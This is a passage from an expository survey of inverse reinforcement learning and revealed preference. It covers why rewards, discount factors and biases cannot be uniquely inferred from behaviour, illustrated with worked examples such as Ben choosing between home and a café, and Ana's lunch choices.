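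Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume more about the reward and get a better rate. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as journey time and fuel use, and give the observer n independent trajectories. The squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so halving it takes twice as much data. Earlier bounds on the error in how well a fitted reward explains the expert's behaviour shrank in proportion to 1/√n, so halving them took four times as much. For deterministic environments and a correct model, they prove the new rate is the best possible, again up to logarithmic factors.

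For a single choice between two options, their rate reduces to the formula behind the table. They, too, measure error in a way that gives little importance to errors in weights that barely affect behaviour, and their guarantee holds only once n reaches a minimum, which rises steeply as the agent becomes nearly deterministic. The guarantee also covers agents who do not fit the model, but the estimate then settles on the best-fitting weights. These may differ from the agent's own, in which case more data would make the observer more confident in the wrong weights.

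### Response times as evidence

Economists have a more basic worry about noise. If an observer knows nothing about the distribution of the noise, even a clear majority of choices doesn't show which option is better. For example, the walker who reacts to the weather goes left 70 per cent of the time, although the right-hand path is better on average.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show in *Time Will Tell* that an observer can often avoid this problem by timing the decisions, because people decide faster when the difference between the options is larger. Psychologists have found this in tasks as different as comparing numbers and picking a favourite colour. The walker presumably chooses the woods quickly when it rains and hesitates on dry days.

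Let p be the probability that someone chooses x over y, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the shares of her x choices and y choices that she makes within time t. As Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) had already proved in a working paper, her choices reveal that x is at least as good as y if

(1 − p) F_y(t) ≤ p F_x(t) for every t

In other words, by any given time, at least as many decisions have gone to x as to y. Suppose the walker takes one second to decide on wet days and four on dry ones. After two seconds, 30 per cent of her decisions have gone to the right and none to the left. The condition fails, so the observer is right not to conclude that left is better.

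The proof is short. Write D for the difference in value between x and y as the person feels it at the moment of choice. If she chooses x within time t, D must be above some size v, and if she chooses y within time t, D must be below −v. The condition therefore says that, for every v, D is at least as likely to be above v as below −v. Adding up over all v gives

E[D] = ∫₀^∞ [P(D > v) − P(D < −v)] dv ≥ 0

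Since the noise averages zero, E[D] is the true difference in value. The observer doesn't have to know how much faster people decide when the difference is larger, as long as the relation is the same for both options. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if the noise is symmetric, as it is under softmax with two options, the condition always holds for the option the person prefers. The observer therefore loses nothing by being cautious in that case.

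Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, tested the method on data that the economist John Clithero had collected from 31 people choosing between snacks. They report that slightly more than 60 per cent of the stochastic choices met the condition. They also used each person's choices between 17 snacks and a single reference snack to predict which of any two of the 17 that person would choose, which required them to assume symmetric noise. For each snack, they found the time by which half of all decisions between it and the reference had gone to the snack, and they ranked snacks with shorter times higher. Suppose Ana picks noodles over an apple 80 per cent of the time, and a sandwich over an apple equally often. These percentages don't show whether she prefers noodles or the sandwich. But if half of her decisions between noodles and the apple have gone to noodles after two seconds,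 and the sandwich takes three seconds to reach half, the method predicts that she prefers noodles.

About 80 per cent of the predictions were correct, compared with about 74 per cent for a softmax model. Many of the predictions were easy because the person liked one snack more than the reference and the other less. For predictions that depended on response times alone, Benkert and colleagues report an accuracy of about 65 per cent, rising to 100 per cent for the pairs with the largest differences in timing. Response times therefore carry information about the strength of preferences, but a small difference in timing is weak evidence.

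Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, found a larger advantage in choices between gambles. Their predictions were right for 76 and 72 per cent of new choices in two data sets, while none of the standard models got above 60 and 59 per cent. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of timing, because the standard models, unlike the new method, also had to describe each person's attitude to risk with a fixed formula. When they added the Fechnerian assumption to predict choice frequencies, the advantage disappeared.

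Researchers have also timed people whose choices seem to form cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, as those of some of Tversky's students did. According to Benkert and colleagues, a sizeable fraction of such choices met the condition at every step, so noise around consistent preferences cannot explain them. People who choose this way therefore have no gaps between options to measure.

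The method makes its own assumption about how people decide, which is that value is related to decision speed in the same way for both options. If habit moves Ana's starting point in the drift-diffusion model towards noodles, she chooses noodles more often and decides faster when she does, even if she likes a sandwich just as much. Her choices then meet the condition and seem to reveal a preference that she doesn't have.

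The condition also shows only which of two options is better. The comparison with a reference ranks two gaps by size but doesn't measure them. Benkert and colleagues point out that an observer who knew exactly how decision time depends on the difference in value could recover the whole distribution of D. Without that knowledge, she learns only the features of the distribution that stay the same when the scale is stretched. To say that noodles are better by 1, she has to assume a particular link between value and either choice frequency or decision speed.

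## What the policy leaves undetermined about rewards and values

An observer who assumes the softmax rule and knows β can infer the differences between Q-values. To find the rewards, she must also separate what the agent gains now from what it expects to gain later. She can't do this from behaviour in a single environment, and Rawat and Rust count this among the basic problems that economics and machine learning share.

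### Why any value function fits

The recipe for recovering rewards from an entropy-regularised policy follows from the softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation:

R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

With unlimited data, the observer knows everything on the right-hand side except the value function v. She can learn nothing about v from the policy, because every choice of v gives a reward that produces exactly the same behaviour, as Cao and colleagues prove.

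To see why, choose any v, define R by the formula, and suppose for the moment that the agent values states according to v. The Q-value of an action is then (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s), and the soft value of the state is

(1/β) ln Σ_a exp(β Q(s, a)) = v(s) + (1/β) ln Σ_a π(a | s) = v(s)

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the soft Bellman equation for this reward, and applying softmax to the Q-values gives back π.

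We still have to check that no other function satisfies the equation. Suppose W also satisfies it, and let m be the largest amount by which W exceeds v in any state. Replacing v with W raises the Q-value of each action by at most γm, so it raises the soft value of each state by at most γm. But in one state the rise is m, so m ≤ γm. Since γ is less than 1, m can't be positive, so W never exceeds v. The same argument with v and W swapped shows that v never exceeds W, so the two are equal, and v is the agent's value function.

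Counting unknowns gives the same result. The probabilities of k actions add up to 1, so the policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers for the k rewards in each state, which leaves one number free per state. One of these freedoms, raising v by the same amount c in every state, is harmless because it adds (1 − γ)c to every reward, and an agent that goes on forever collects this extra reward whatever it does.

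The term v(s) − γ E[v(s′)] is a case of *potential shaping*, with the potential Φ equal to −v. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to a reward never changes which policies are optimal. Along any path, the agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it one step later, with discounting that makes the two cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent can't change where it started. Someone designing a reward can therefore add such terms as hints along the way without changing the goal, but an observer can't tell whether the agent's own reward contains them.

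### A deposit at the café

Suppose Ben works remotely and starts each hour either at home or at a café. He can stay where he is or switch to the other place. At home he switches 75 per cent of the time, and at the café he stays 75 per cent of the time. Let β be 1 and γ be 0.9. The table shows two rewards that fit this behaviour. The first comes from setting v to 0 in both places, and the second from setting v to 0 at home and 10 at the café.

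| Reward | Home, stay | Home, switch | Café, stay | Café, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −1.386 | −0.288 | −0.288 | −1.386 |
| Deposit | −1.386 | −9.288 | 0.712 | 8.614 |

The plain reward is the logarithm of each probability. If this is Ben's reward, both places have equally good futures, and he could ignore the future without changing his behaviour. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume an agent that is short-sighted in this way.

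The other reward adds a deposit scheme to the plain one. Going to the café lowers Ben's reward by 9, each hour he stays there adds 1, and leaving adds 10. Since γ is 0.9, getting 10 back an hour later is worth 9 now, and the 1 he gets for each hour he stays compensates him for waiting. He neither gains nor loses from the scheme, so it never affects what he does.

The two rewards lead to different predictions once the environment changes. Suppose the café's door jams, so that Ben can still try to leave but stays where he is. Under the plain reward, he still leaves home 75 per cent of the time. Under the deposit reward, he now gets 10 back every time he pushes the door, so he leaves home about 99.97 per cent of the time and, once at the café, does almost nothing but push the door. The observer could not have predicted which would happen from any amount of data collected before the door jammed.

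Cao and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave a program the exact policy, so there was no sampling error, and let it search for a reward from six random starting points. Each time it found a reward that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but was not the true one.

The prediction about the jammed door depends on Ben getting his refund for pushing the door. If he gets it only when he arrives home, he gets nothing for pushing a jammed door, and he behaves the same way under both rewards. While the door worked, pushing it and arriving home always went together, so we can't tell from the record which of them he cares about.

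Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the result they prove about changed environments relies on letting rewards depend on the next state in this way. The data then determine only an action's average reward over the results it can have, and don't constrain the rewards for results that never occurred. Ben never stayed inside after pushing the door, so the reward for doing so could be any number, even if the observer knew v. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, the observer is missing only v, though in Ben's case that is still a serious problem.

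### High stakes or careless choices

As with single choices, multiplying all of Ben's rewards by ten and dividing β by ten leaves his policy unchanged. A careful agent with little at stake can therefore behave exactly like a careless agent with a lot at stake.

Researchers usually deal with this by choosing a unit. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets β to 1 and interprets all rewards in the resulting units, as is standard in both fields. This doesn't affect comparisons among one person's rewards as long as that person's β stays the same, but it matters when the observer compares different people. Suppose Ben chooses the café over his home 75 per cent of the time and a colleague chooses it 95 per cent of the time. The colleague may care more about the café, or she may choose more carefully,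 so their choices don't show who should get the last free table.

In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) try to estimate β and the rewards together. They study games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and each player chooses by softmax, given how the other plays. The payoffs are a weighted sum of known features. If the features vary enough, choice frequencies determine the weights multiplied by β. To separate β from the weights, they assume that the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) is known, which lets them calculate β unless the players choose completely at random.

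In simulations with 10,000 observed choices, the true β was 0.5 and the true size of the weights was 1. The average error in the weights was 0.12 for the new method and 0.14 for a standard method that used the correct β. When the standard method assumed a β of 1 or 0.25, the error rose to 0.50 and 1.04. These errors are expected, because doubling β halves the estimated weights and halving β doubles them. The comparison favours the new method because it was given the true size of the weights. The new method replaces an assumption about β with one about the size of the weights, so it is useful only to someone who has a better idea of the stakes than of how carefully the players choose.

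If the assumed size is wrong, the estimate of 1/β is wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights of the features are still right. Virk and colleagues confirmed this for assumed sizes from a tenth to ten times the true size. For many purposes, the observer needs only the relative weights.

The policy also doesn't determine the discount factor γ. The formula for R works for any γ, so for every degree of patience there is a reward that fits Ben's behaviour. Van der Laan and colleagues treat γ as known because estimating it takes extra assumptions or other kinds of data. All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent plans, and she would know even less if she didn't.

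### Watching a second agent

Carla has the same rewards as Ben but is less patient, with a γ of 0.5. If both have the plain reward, she behaves exactly as he does, because under that reward neither place leads to a better future. If both have the deposit reward, she leaves home only about 5 per cent of the time, because getting 10 back an hour later is worth only 5 to her, less than the 9 she gives up by leaving.

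Suppose the observer sees Carla behave exactly like Ben. Write h and c for the values that Ben attaches to being at home and at the café, and h′ and c′ for Carla's. The formula for R must give the same rewards for both of them, and since their policies are identical, the logarithms cancel. That leaves four equations:

Home, stay: 0.1h = 0.5h′

Café, stay: 0.1c = 0.5c′

Home, switch: h − 0.9c = h′ − 0.5c′

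Café, switch: c − 0.9h = c′ − 0.5h′

The first two equations give h′ = 0.2h and c′ = 0.2c. The third then becomes 0.8h = 0.8c, so h and c are equal. This rules out the deposit, and the rewards must be the plain ones plus some constant. The fourth equation is a check, and it holds. If Carla's choices had violated it, no single reward could have explained both agents' behaviour.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two agents who share a reward but differ in their discount factors or in how their environments respond to actions. If the equations leave only a constant free, then at most one reward fits both agents, up to that constant. In their simulation, the policies of two agents with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25 were together enough to recover the true reward, up to a constant and a small numerical error.

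Rolland and colleagues give an easy way to check the condition. With n states there are 2n unknown values, and 2n − 1 of the equations must be independent. For Ben and Carla, three of the four equations must be independent. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, they found that the condition held when one agent's moves went astray 40 per cent of the time and the other's 20 per cent. It also held when the two agents had the same grid but different discount factors.

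If the environment changes, even slightly, the observer can compare Ben's behaviour before and after the change, so she doesn't need Carla. Suppose the café door sticks one time in ten. Ben still tries to leave 25 per cent of the time with the plain reward, but about 40 per cent with the deposit reward, because he sometimes gets his refund without having to leave. The observer can use this difference to predict what would happen if the door jammed completely.

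These methods depend on the assumption that the reward is the same in both cases. Patient and impatient people may well differ in their tastes too, so watching one person before and after a change is safer, as long as the change doesn't affect what that person wants. The two cases must also differ enough, because if they are nearly the same, the equations are nearly dependent, and small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the rewards.

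Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh had already shown in 2016 that observing a deterministic agent in several environments helps to identify its reward. As Cao and colleagues describe the result, suitably chosen environments let an observer recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to a constant and a scale. No set of environments can reveal the scale, because an optimal agent makes the same choices in every environment when all its rewards double. With a softmax agent, two environments are typically enough, the reward may also depend on the action, and the observer can learn the scale too if she knows β.

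Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the full reward if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. Suppose Ben's state includes the weather, which he cannot influence. Adding 10 to his reward in every rainy hour would not change his choices or anyone else's, so the observer cannot learn whether he likes rain. Economic models often include variables of this kind, such as customer demand or stock market movements.

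### Fixing part of the reward by assumption

With only one agent and one environment, the observer can make an assumption about the reward itself. Economists often assume that one action has a reward of 0 in every state. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that this assumption determines all the other rewards, and that knowing the average reward in each state under some reference policy is also enough. Those averages might come from a separate data set that includes rewards.

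We could also assume that Ben's reward depends only on where he is, not on what he does there. Cao and colleagues give the conditions under which such a reward exists and is unique up to a constant. Ben's policy fits one, though many policies don't.

The next table shows what three assumptions imply about Ben. The last column gives the probability that he leaves home when the café door has jammed but he still gets the same reward for pushing it.

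| Assumption | Home, stay | Home, switch | Café, stay | Café, switch | Leaves home after the door jams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying is worth 0 | 0 | 10.99 | 0 | −10.99 | 68% |
| Switching is worth 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 78% |
| Only the place matters | −1.39 | −1.39 | −0.17 | −0.17 | 82% |

On the first assumption, Ben loves walking to the café and hates walking back. On the second, he mildly prefers working at the café, and on the third, he gains about 1.22 more per hour there than at home. All three fit his past behaviour perfectly but lead to different predictions, so they are more than a choice of units, although economists call them normalisations. An observer therefore needs a reason to believe the one she makes. It may be reasonable to assume that a customer who buys nothing gains nothing, but there is no obvious reason to assume that staying at home is worth exactly as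 much as staying at a café.

A less drastic option is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Rolland and colleagues tried this on a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for reasons outside its control. Observing the firm in two environments gave them 552 independent equations, but they needed 799 to identify the reward fully. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, they could determine the three weights exactly, without even a free constant. They knew these were the right features because they had built the model themselves. To infer the weights for a real firm, an observer would already have to know what its managers care about.

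### Agents with a deadline

Ben's behaviour near a deadline can also separate immediate rewards from future ones. Suppose he works until five o'clock and nothing after that matters to him that day, so only immediate rewards count in the last hour. He still leaves home 75 per cent of the time with the plain reward, but only about once in 2,700 times with the deposit reward, because he has no time to get his deposit back.

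His choices in the last hour therefore show how much better one action is than the other in each place. His choices at home in the hour before also reflect how much better it is to start the last hour at the café. Together, the choices in both hours determine all four rewards up to a constant.

Kuno Kim and colleagues developed this idea for deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extend it to environments with chance events. They assume that the agent knows when the process ends, that the observer knows what the final state is worth to the agent, and that the reward doesn't change over time. If Ben's rewards could differ from hour to hour, the observer would again have a free number for every place in every hour. The observer also needs records of many separate days, since the policy is now different in each hour.

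The agent must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, which rules out environments that run on a fixed cycle. If day and night always alternate, one can add c to every daytime reward and subtract c/γ from every night-time reward without affecting any choice. The agent's actions must also differ enough in how much time they cause it to spend in each state.

### Agents who become impatient

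The results so far assume that each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by the same factor, γ. Psychologists have found that *hyperbolic discounting* describes people better. In this model, a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k, so the weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) illustrate the difference with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the agent wants to buy the membership and use it. Once it has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home. Exponential discounting is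 the only kind that never leads to such reversals.

Agents can deal with a reversal in three ways. A *resolute* agent sticks to its first plan and exercises. A *naïve* agent buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it would go home, so it doesn't buy the membership. Skalse and Abate define a softmax version of each. They prove that for the naïve and sophisticated versions, the observer again has one free number for each state, even if she knows exactly how the agent discounts.

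The consequences are worse than for exponential discounting, because we often don't want to copy the agent's impatience. Someone advising a person who keeps skipping the gym may want to know what he would do if he weighed the future consistently. Skalse and Abate prove that the observer can't in general find this out. In almost any environment that ends after a limited number of steps, as long as some action affects which state comes next, for every reward there is another that leads to the same observed behaviour but to different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The only exceptions are discount factors that give a reward one step away the same weight as the agent does (γ = 0.5 for k = 1), and in some environments the ambiguity remains even for these.

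Ben and Carla illustrate the reason. The plain and deposit rewards produce the same behaviour at one level of patience and different behaviour at another. An observer who watches agents with both levels of patience can tell the rewards apart. If she sees agents with only one level, she can't predict how agents with the other will behave.

### Predictions that don't need the reward

Economists have long asked which predictions they can make without identifying the reward. A prediction is safe if every reward that fits the data leads to it. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) lists several papers on this question for sequences of choices, including ones by Victor Aguirregabiria (2010) and by Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues (2021).

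An observer can safely predict how much better one policy is than another for the agent, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. If Ben is at the café and compares staying there for ever with going home for good, the discounted totals are −2.88 and −13.86 under the plain reward, and 7.12 and −3.86 under the deposit reward. The difference is 10.99 in both cases, because the deposit scheme adds 10 to every policy that starts at the café. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the difference is always preserved, so an observer can compare policies by using the logarithm of the agent's own policy as if it were the reward.

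They also show that the observer can predict what happens when an option disappears, for example when a website drops a product or a hospital stops offering a treatment. Suppose the café owner bricks up the door, so that Ben can't try to leave. Under the deposit reward he never gets his 10 back, but he gets an extra 1 every hour for ever, which from home is worth exactly the 9 he pays. Under both rewards, he therefore leaves home 68 per cent of the time, down from 75. When the door jams, by contrast, the predictions are 75 and 99.97 per cent. The observer can therefore predict the effect of removing an action without knowing which reward is right, but not the effect of changing what an action does. The prediction for the bricked-up door still assumes that softmax correctly describes how choices change with the available options, which is doubtful when some options are near-duplicates, like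 the red and blue buses.

Data from other environments can be enough to predict an agent's behaviour in a new one, even when the new environment changes what actions do. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits two observed agents also predicts a third correctly if and only if observing the third would reveal nothing more about the reward. They tested this on a grid where wind pushed the agent. The agent could not influence the wind, so no number of experts could identify the reward, but observing four experts under different wind conditions was enough to predict the best behaviour under new ones. Similarly, data from two environments did not identify the reward of the firm with fluctuating productivity, but were enough to predict its investments in a third, where productivity fluctuated much more.

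## Telling random error from systematic bias and from preference

Every method so far assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns its rewards into a policy, but an observer of real people usually doesn't know this. If Ana skips lunch, the reason may be noise (she made a random slip), a bias (she regularly underestimates how hungry she will be at three o'clock) or a preference (she doesn't want lunch). All three can lead to the same record of behaviour.

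### Every reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function paired with a *planner*. The planner takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows the environment and the person's whole policy can't tell what the person wants, because for any policy and any reward function there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy. Such a planner always exists because a planner may return the same policy whatever the reward.

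Their policies are deterministic, but the argument also works for stochastic ones. Each row of this table produces Ana's usual lunch probabilities.

| How Ana chooses | Noodles | Sandwich | Nothing | Best lunch for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with β = 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Noodles |
| Softmax with β = −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Softmax with β = 1, but she overrates noodles by 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Sandwich |
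| Same probabilities whatever she wants | 0 | 0 | 0 | All equal |

In the second row, every reward and β have changed sign. For a single choice,

exp(βR) = exp((−β)(−R))

so an agent who tends to choose what she likes has the same policy as one with the opposite tastes who tends to choose what she dislikes. This also holds for sequences of choices. If we replace R, Q, V and β in the soft Bellman equation by −R, −Q, −V and −β, both lines of the equation remain true. The action probabilities depend only on the product βQ, so they don't change either. An observer who has only the policy already has to assume the size of β, and now she has to assume its sign as well. If she gets the sign wrong, her assistant will keep Ana from eating.

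Watching the agent in a second environment doesn't help here, because the reversed pair makes the same predictions in every environment, though it often does separate rewards that differ by potential shaping. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a rival to general relativity that makes the same predictions. No data can change the relative probability of the two theories, but this is harmless in physics because either theory can be used to make predictions, whereas opposite reward functions lead to opposite advice.

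### Does simplicity help?

Most of these explanations seem contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual scientific preference for simple explanations doesn't rule them out. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

Any planner and reward that together fit the policy also generate it, since one short instruction applies the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But short instructions also turn the policy into absurd pairs. One combines a planner that always follows the policy with a reward of 0 for everything. Another combines a planner that takes the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. These are about as simple as any pair that fits the policy can be. Counting running time as well as program length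 doesn't rule them out.

The last premise is that the right pair is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture. They point out that a realistic planner must specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so a list of biases seems to contain information that the policy lacks.

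This premise is the weakest part of the argument. A person's behaviour is very complex, so the right pair may be very complex too and still be the shortest way to describe it. If the brain does produce behaviour by pursuing goals with certain biases, a program that describes those goals and biases might be shorter than any other. One could make a similar argument against physics, where the "law" that everything happens exactly as it did fits every observation.

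Even if this objection succeeds, the reversed pair remains. Adding two minus signs turns either pair into the other, so which of them has the shorter program may depend on the programming language.

### What else an observer can use

People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions don't come from observing behaviour alone. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* points out that a simple assumption can single out a very complex reward function. For example, assuming that β is positive takes one line and rules out the reversed reward, however complicated Ana's tastes are. But anyone who relies on this assumption accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's main point, since no behaviour could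 refute someone who assumed the opposite.

An observer might also look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, he is playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence. If Alice were a program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

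This evidence goes beyond the policy, but someone has to interpret it. A variable called "cards" might not represent cards, and it is much harder to find out what a pattern of brain activity represents than what a variable does. Asking Alice what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is one more action. If she always acts against her own wishes, her answer would go against them too.

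### Temptation and false beliefs

A more practical approach is to list the planners that people plausibly use and give each a prior probability. Evans and colleagues do this for agents who choose by softmax but may have false beliefs or be hyperbolic discounters, either naïve or sophisticated. The observer infers the agent's tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise together.

In one case from Evans and colleagues, a man eats out three times. Twice he ends up at a donut shop, and once he reaches a vegetarian café by a long route that avoids passing a donut shop. An observer who assumes softmax noise and consistent discounting infers that he prefers donuts, and she has to treat the café visit as an error. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café. On this account, he finds donuts hard to resist when they are close, and he took the long route to avoid the temptation.

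The answer depends on how much noise the observer allows. If she thinks very noisy choices are unlikely, she needs another explanation for the long route, and the probability that he prefers the café rises above 0.59. Random error and temptation are competing explanations of the same walk, so her prior over one affects what she concludes about the other.

Evans and colleagues showed the three outings to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought the man preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split. This result fits the model's uncertainty and counts against the rule that people prefer whatever they choose most often. But agreement with human judges shows only that the model's assumptions match theirs. Evans and colleagues want to find another standard for testing such methods.

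The long route has a different explanation if it passes a noodle shop that has closed. The walk suggests that the man likes noodles if he probably thought the shop was open, but it is no evidence of how much he likes them if he knew it was closed. Forty people wrote their own explanations of this walk without knowing what the man believed or had done before, and another 31 explained a walk that ended at a donut shop. For both walks, the model's three most plausible kinds of explanation matched the participants', with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. In another experiment, 120 people who knew that the man was well informed and had seen him go to the café twice before gave temptation the highest ratings.

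Allowing for false beliefs adds many unknowns. With 100 states and three actions, a softmax policy gives the observer 200 independent numbers, but the agent's beliefs about where each action leads can involve about 30,000. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore studies what an agent might do given the observer's uncertainty about the agent's beliefs, without trying to determine those beliefs exactly.

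Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This assumption rules out the man who walks to a closed noodle shop. Where the reward is known, an observer can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, which assumes that a server gains 1 from winning a game and 0 from losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, an observer can then use where players serve to infer how they think the direction of a serve affects their chances of winning.

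A bias can help the observer infer rewards if the observer understands it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a dangerous hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which reward is larger.

### Noise that fits any behaviour

An unrestricted noise term causes much the same problem as an unrestricted planner. Game theorists have studied this problem in *quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. It applies the random utility model to games, so each player responds to how the others play, but her payoffs are subject to hidden shocks. With the usual Gumbel shocks, the players choose by softmax. The model often fits behaviour in experiments far better than the standard theory, in which players make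 no mistakes.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, examined how much evidence a good fit provides for the model. They proved that the model can fit any behaviour in any single game, as long as every action has some chance of occurring. This holds even if the random shocks to the payoffs of different actions must be independent, or must have the same distribution, but requiring both does restrict behaviour.

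The proof also covers a person choosing alone. Suppose Ana chooses between noodles, which are worth 2 to her, and a sandwich, which is worth 1, and she picks the sandwich 90 per cent of the time. The observer can leave the value of the noodles unchanged and add a random shock to the value of the sandwich, equal to 1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1. The shock averages zero. Whenever it is positive, the sandwich is worth 2.5 and Ana chooses it, so the model fits her 90 per cent rate exactly.

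Similar shocks would fit any other percentage, so the perfect fit is no evidence for the model. As Haile and colleagues point out, an observer who didn't know what the two lunches were worth would learn nothing about their worth from Ana's choices.

A model can be refuted only if it rules something out. If the shocks are independent and have the same distribution, Ana should choose the better option more often, so a long record of her choosing sandwiches 90 per cent of the time would refute the model. Softmax rules out more because, with three options and known values, the observer has two independent probabilities to explain and only β to adjust.

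An observer can also make the model testable by keeping the shocks the same when circumstances change. Suppose the noodles improve and are now worth 2.6. With the shocks above, a sandwich is never worth more than 2.5, so Ana should stop having sandwiches. If she still has one on most days, those shocks were wrong. An observer who fits new shocks after every change can't be proved wrong in this way, but she also can't use the model to predict what Ana will choose after a change.

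Several later proposals avoid assuming an exact distribution. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) restricts the choice probabilities directly, requiring that a better action be more likely than a worse one and that an action become more likely when its expected payoff rises. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) develops a test for data from several games. Roughly, when payoffs change, choices must on the whole shift towards the actions that have gained.

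Such restrictions can fail. Haile and colleagues cite one study that formally rejected a fixed distribution of shocks, and another in which a fixed distribution predicted behaviour poorly across different games. Such a failure gives the observer a reason to look for a bias or to reconsider what she thinks the person values, but it doesn't show which of the two she should do.

### Learning the planner from examples

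An observer could try to learn people's biases from data instead of guessing them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated agents moving around small grids, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Of the six agents, one was optimal, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident, one was underconfident, and two were hyperbolic discounters, one naïve and one sophisticated. Each also had a version with softmax noise.

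A neural network served as the planner. In the first method, it learned from 7,000 examples with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The second method used no known rewards. The network first learned to imitate an optimal agent, and then the researchers adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. They compared both methods with networks that assumed an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. They scored each method by planning optimally for the rewards it inferred and measuring the true reward earned by that plan, as a share of the maximum.

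| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67% |
| Assume the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Start from an optimal planner, then adjust it | 86% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 3% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, but only with extra help. The version that learned from scratch did not assume that the demonstrators were competent, and the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. Yet it predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves in new grids better than any other method, with 72 per cent correct against 64 per cent for the version that started from an optimal planner. Someone choosing a method by its predictions would therefore have picked this one despite its poor rewards, which is an extreme form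 of the danger that Steinhardt and Evans describe.

The neural network also lowered scores. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner, the score for an optimal demonstrator rose from about 87 to 98 per cent. The exact planner also scored at least 87 per cent for every biased but noise-free demonstrator, although it made no allowance for bias. These biases may have done little harm because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square shows where it is, and going there and staying put earns nearly the maximum. The same planner scored only 9 per cent for the demonstrator with only softmax noise. The grids were therefore a fairly mild test of systematic bias, and a harder test might give learned planners a larger advantage.

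Both successful methods assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. The assumption also doesn't exclude the reversed pair, because an agent can consistently minimise the opposite reward. To exclude that pair, the observer must also know some of the rewards or assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal. An observer of real people might know the rewards in a game with a clear score, but a person's biases in a game may differ from their biases at lunch.

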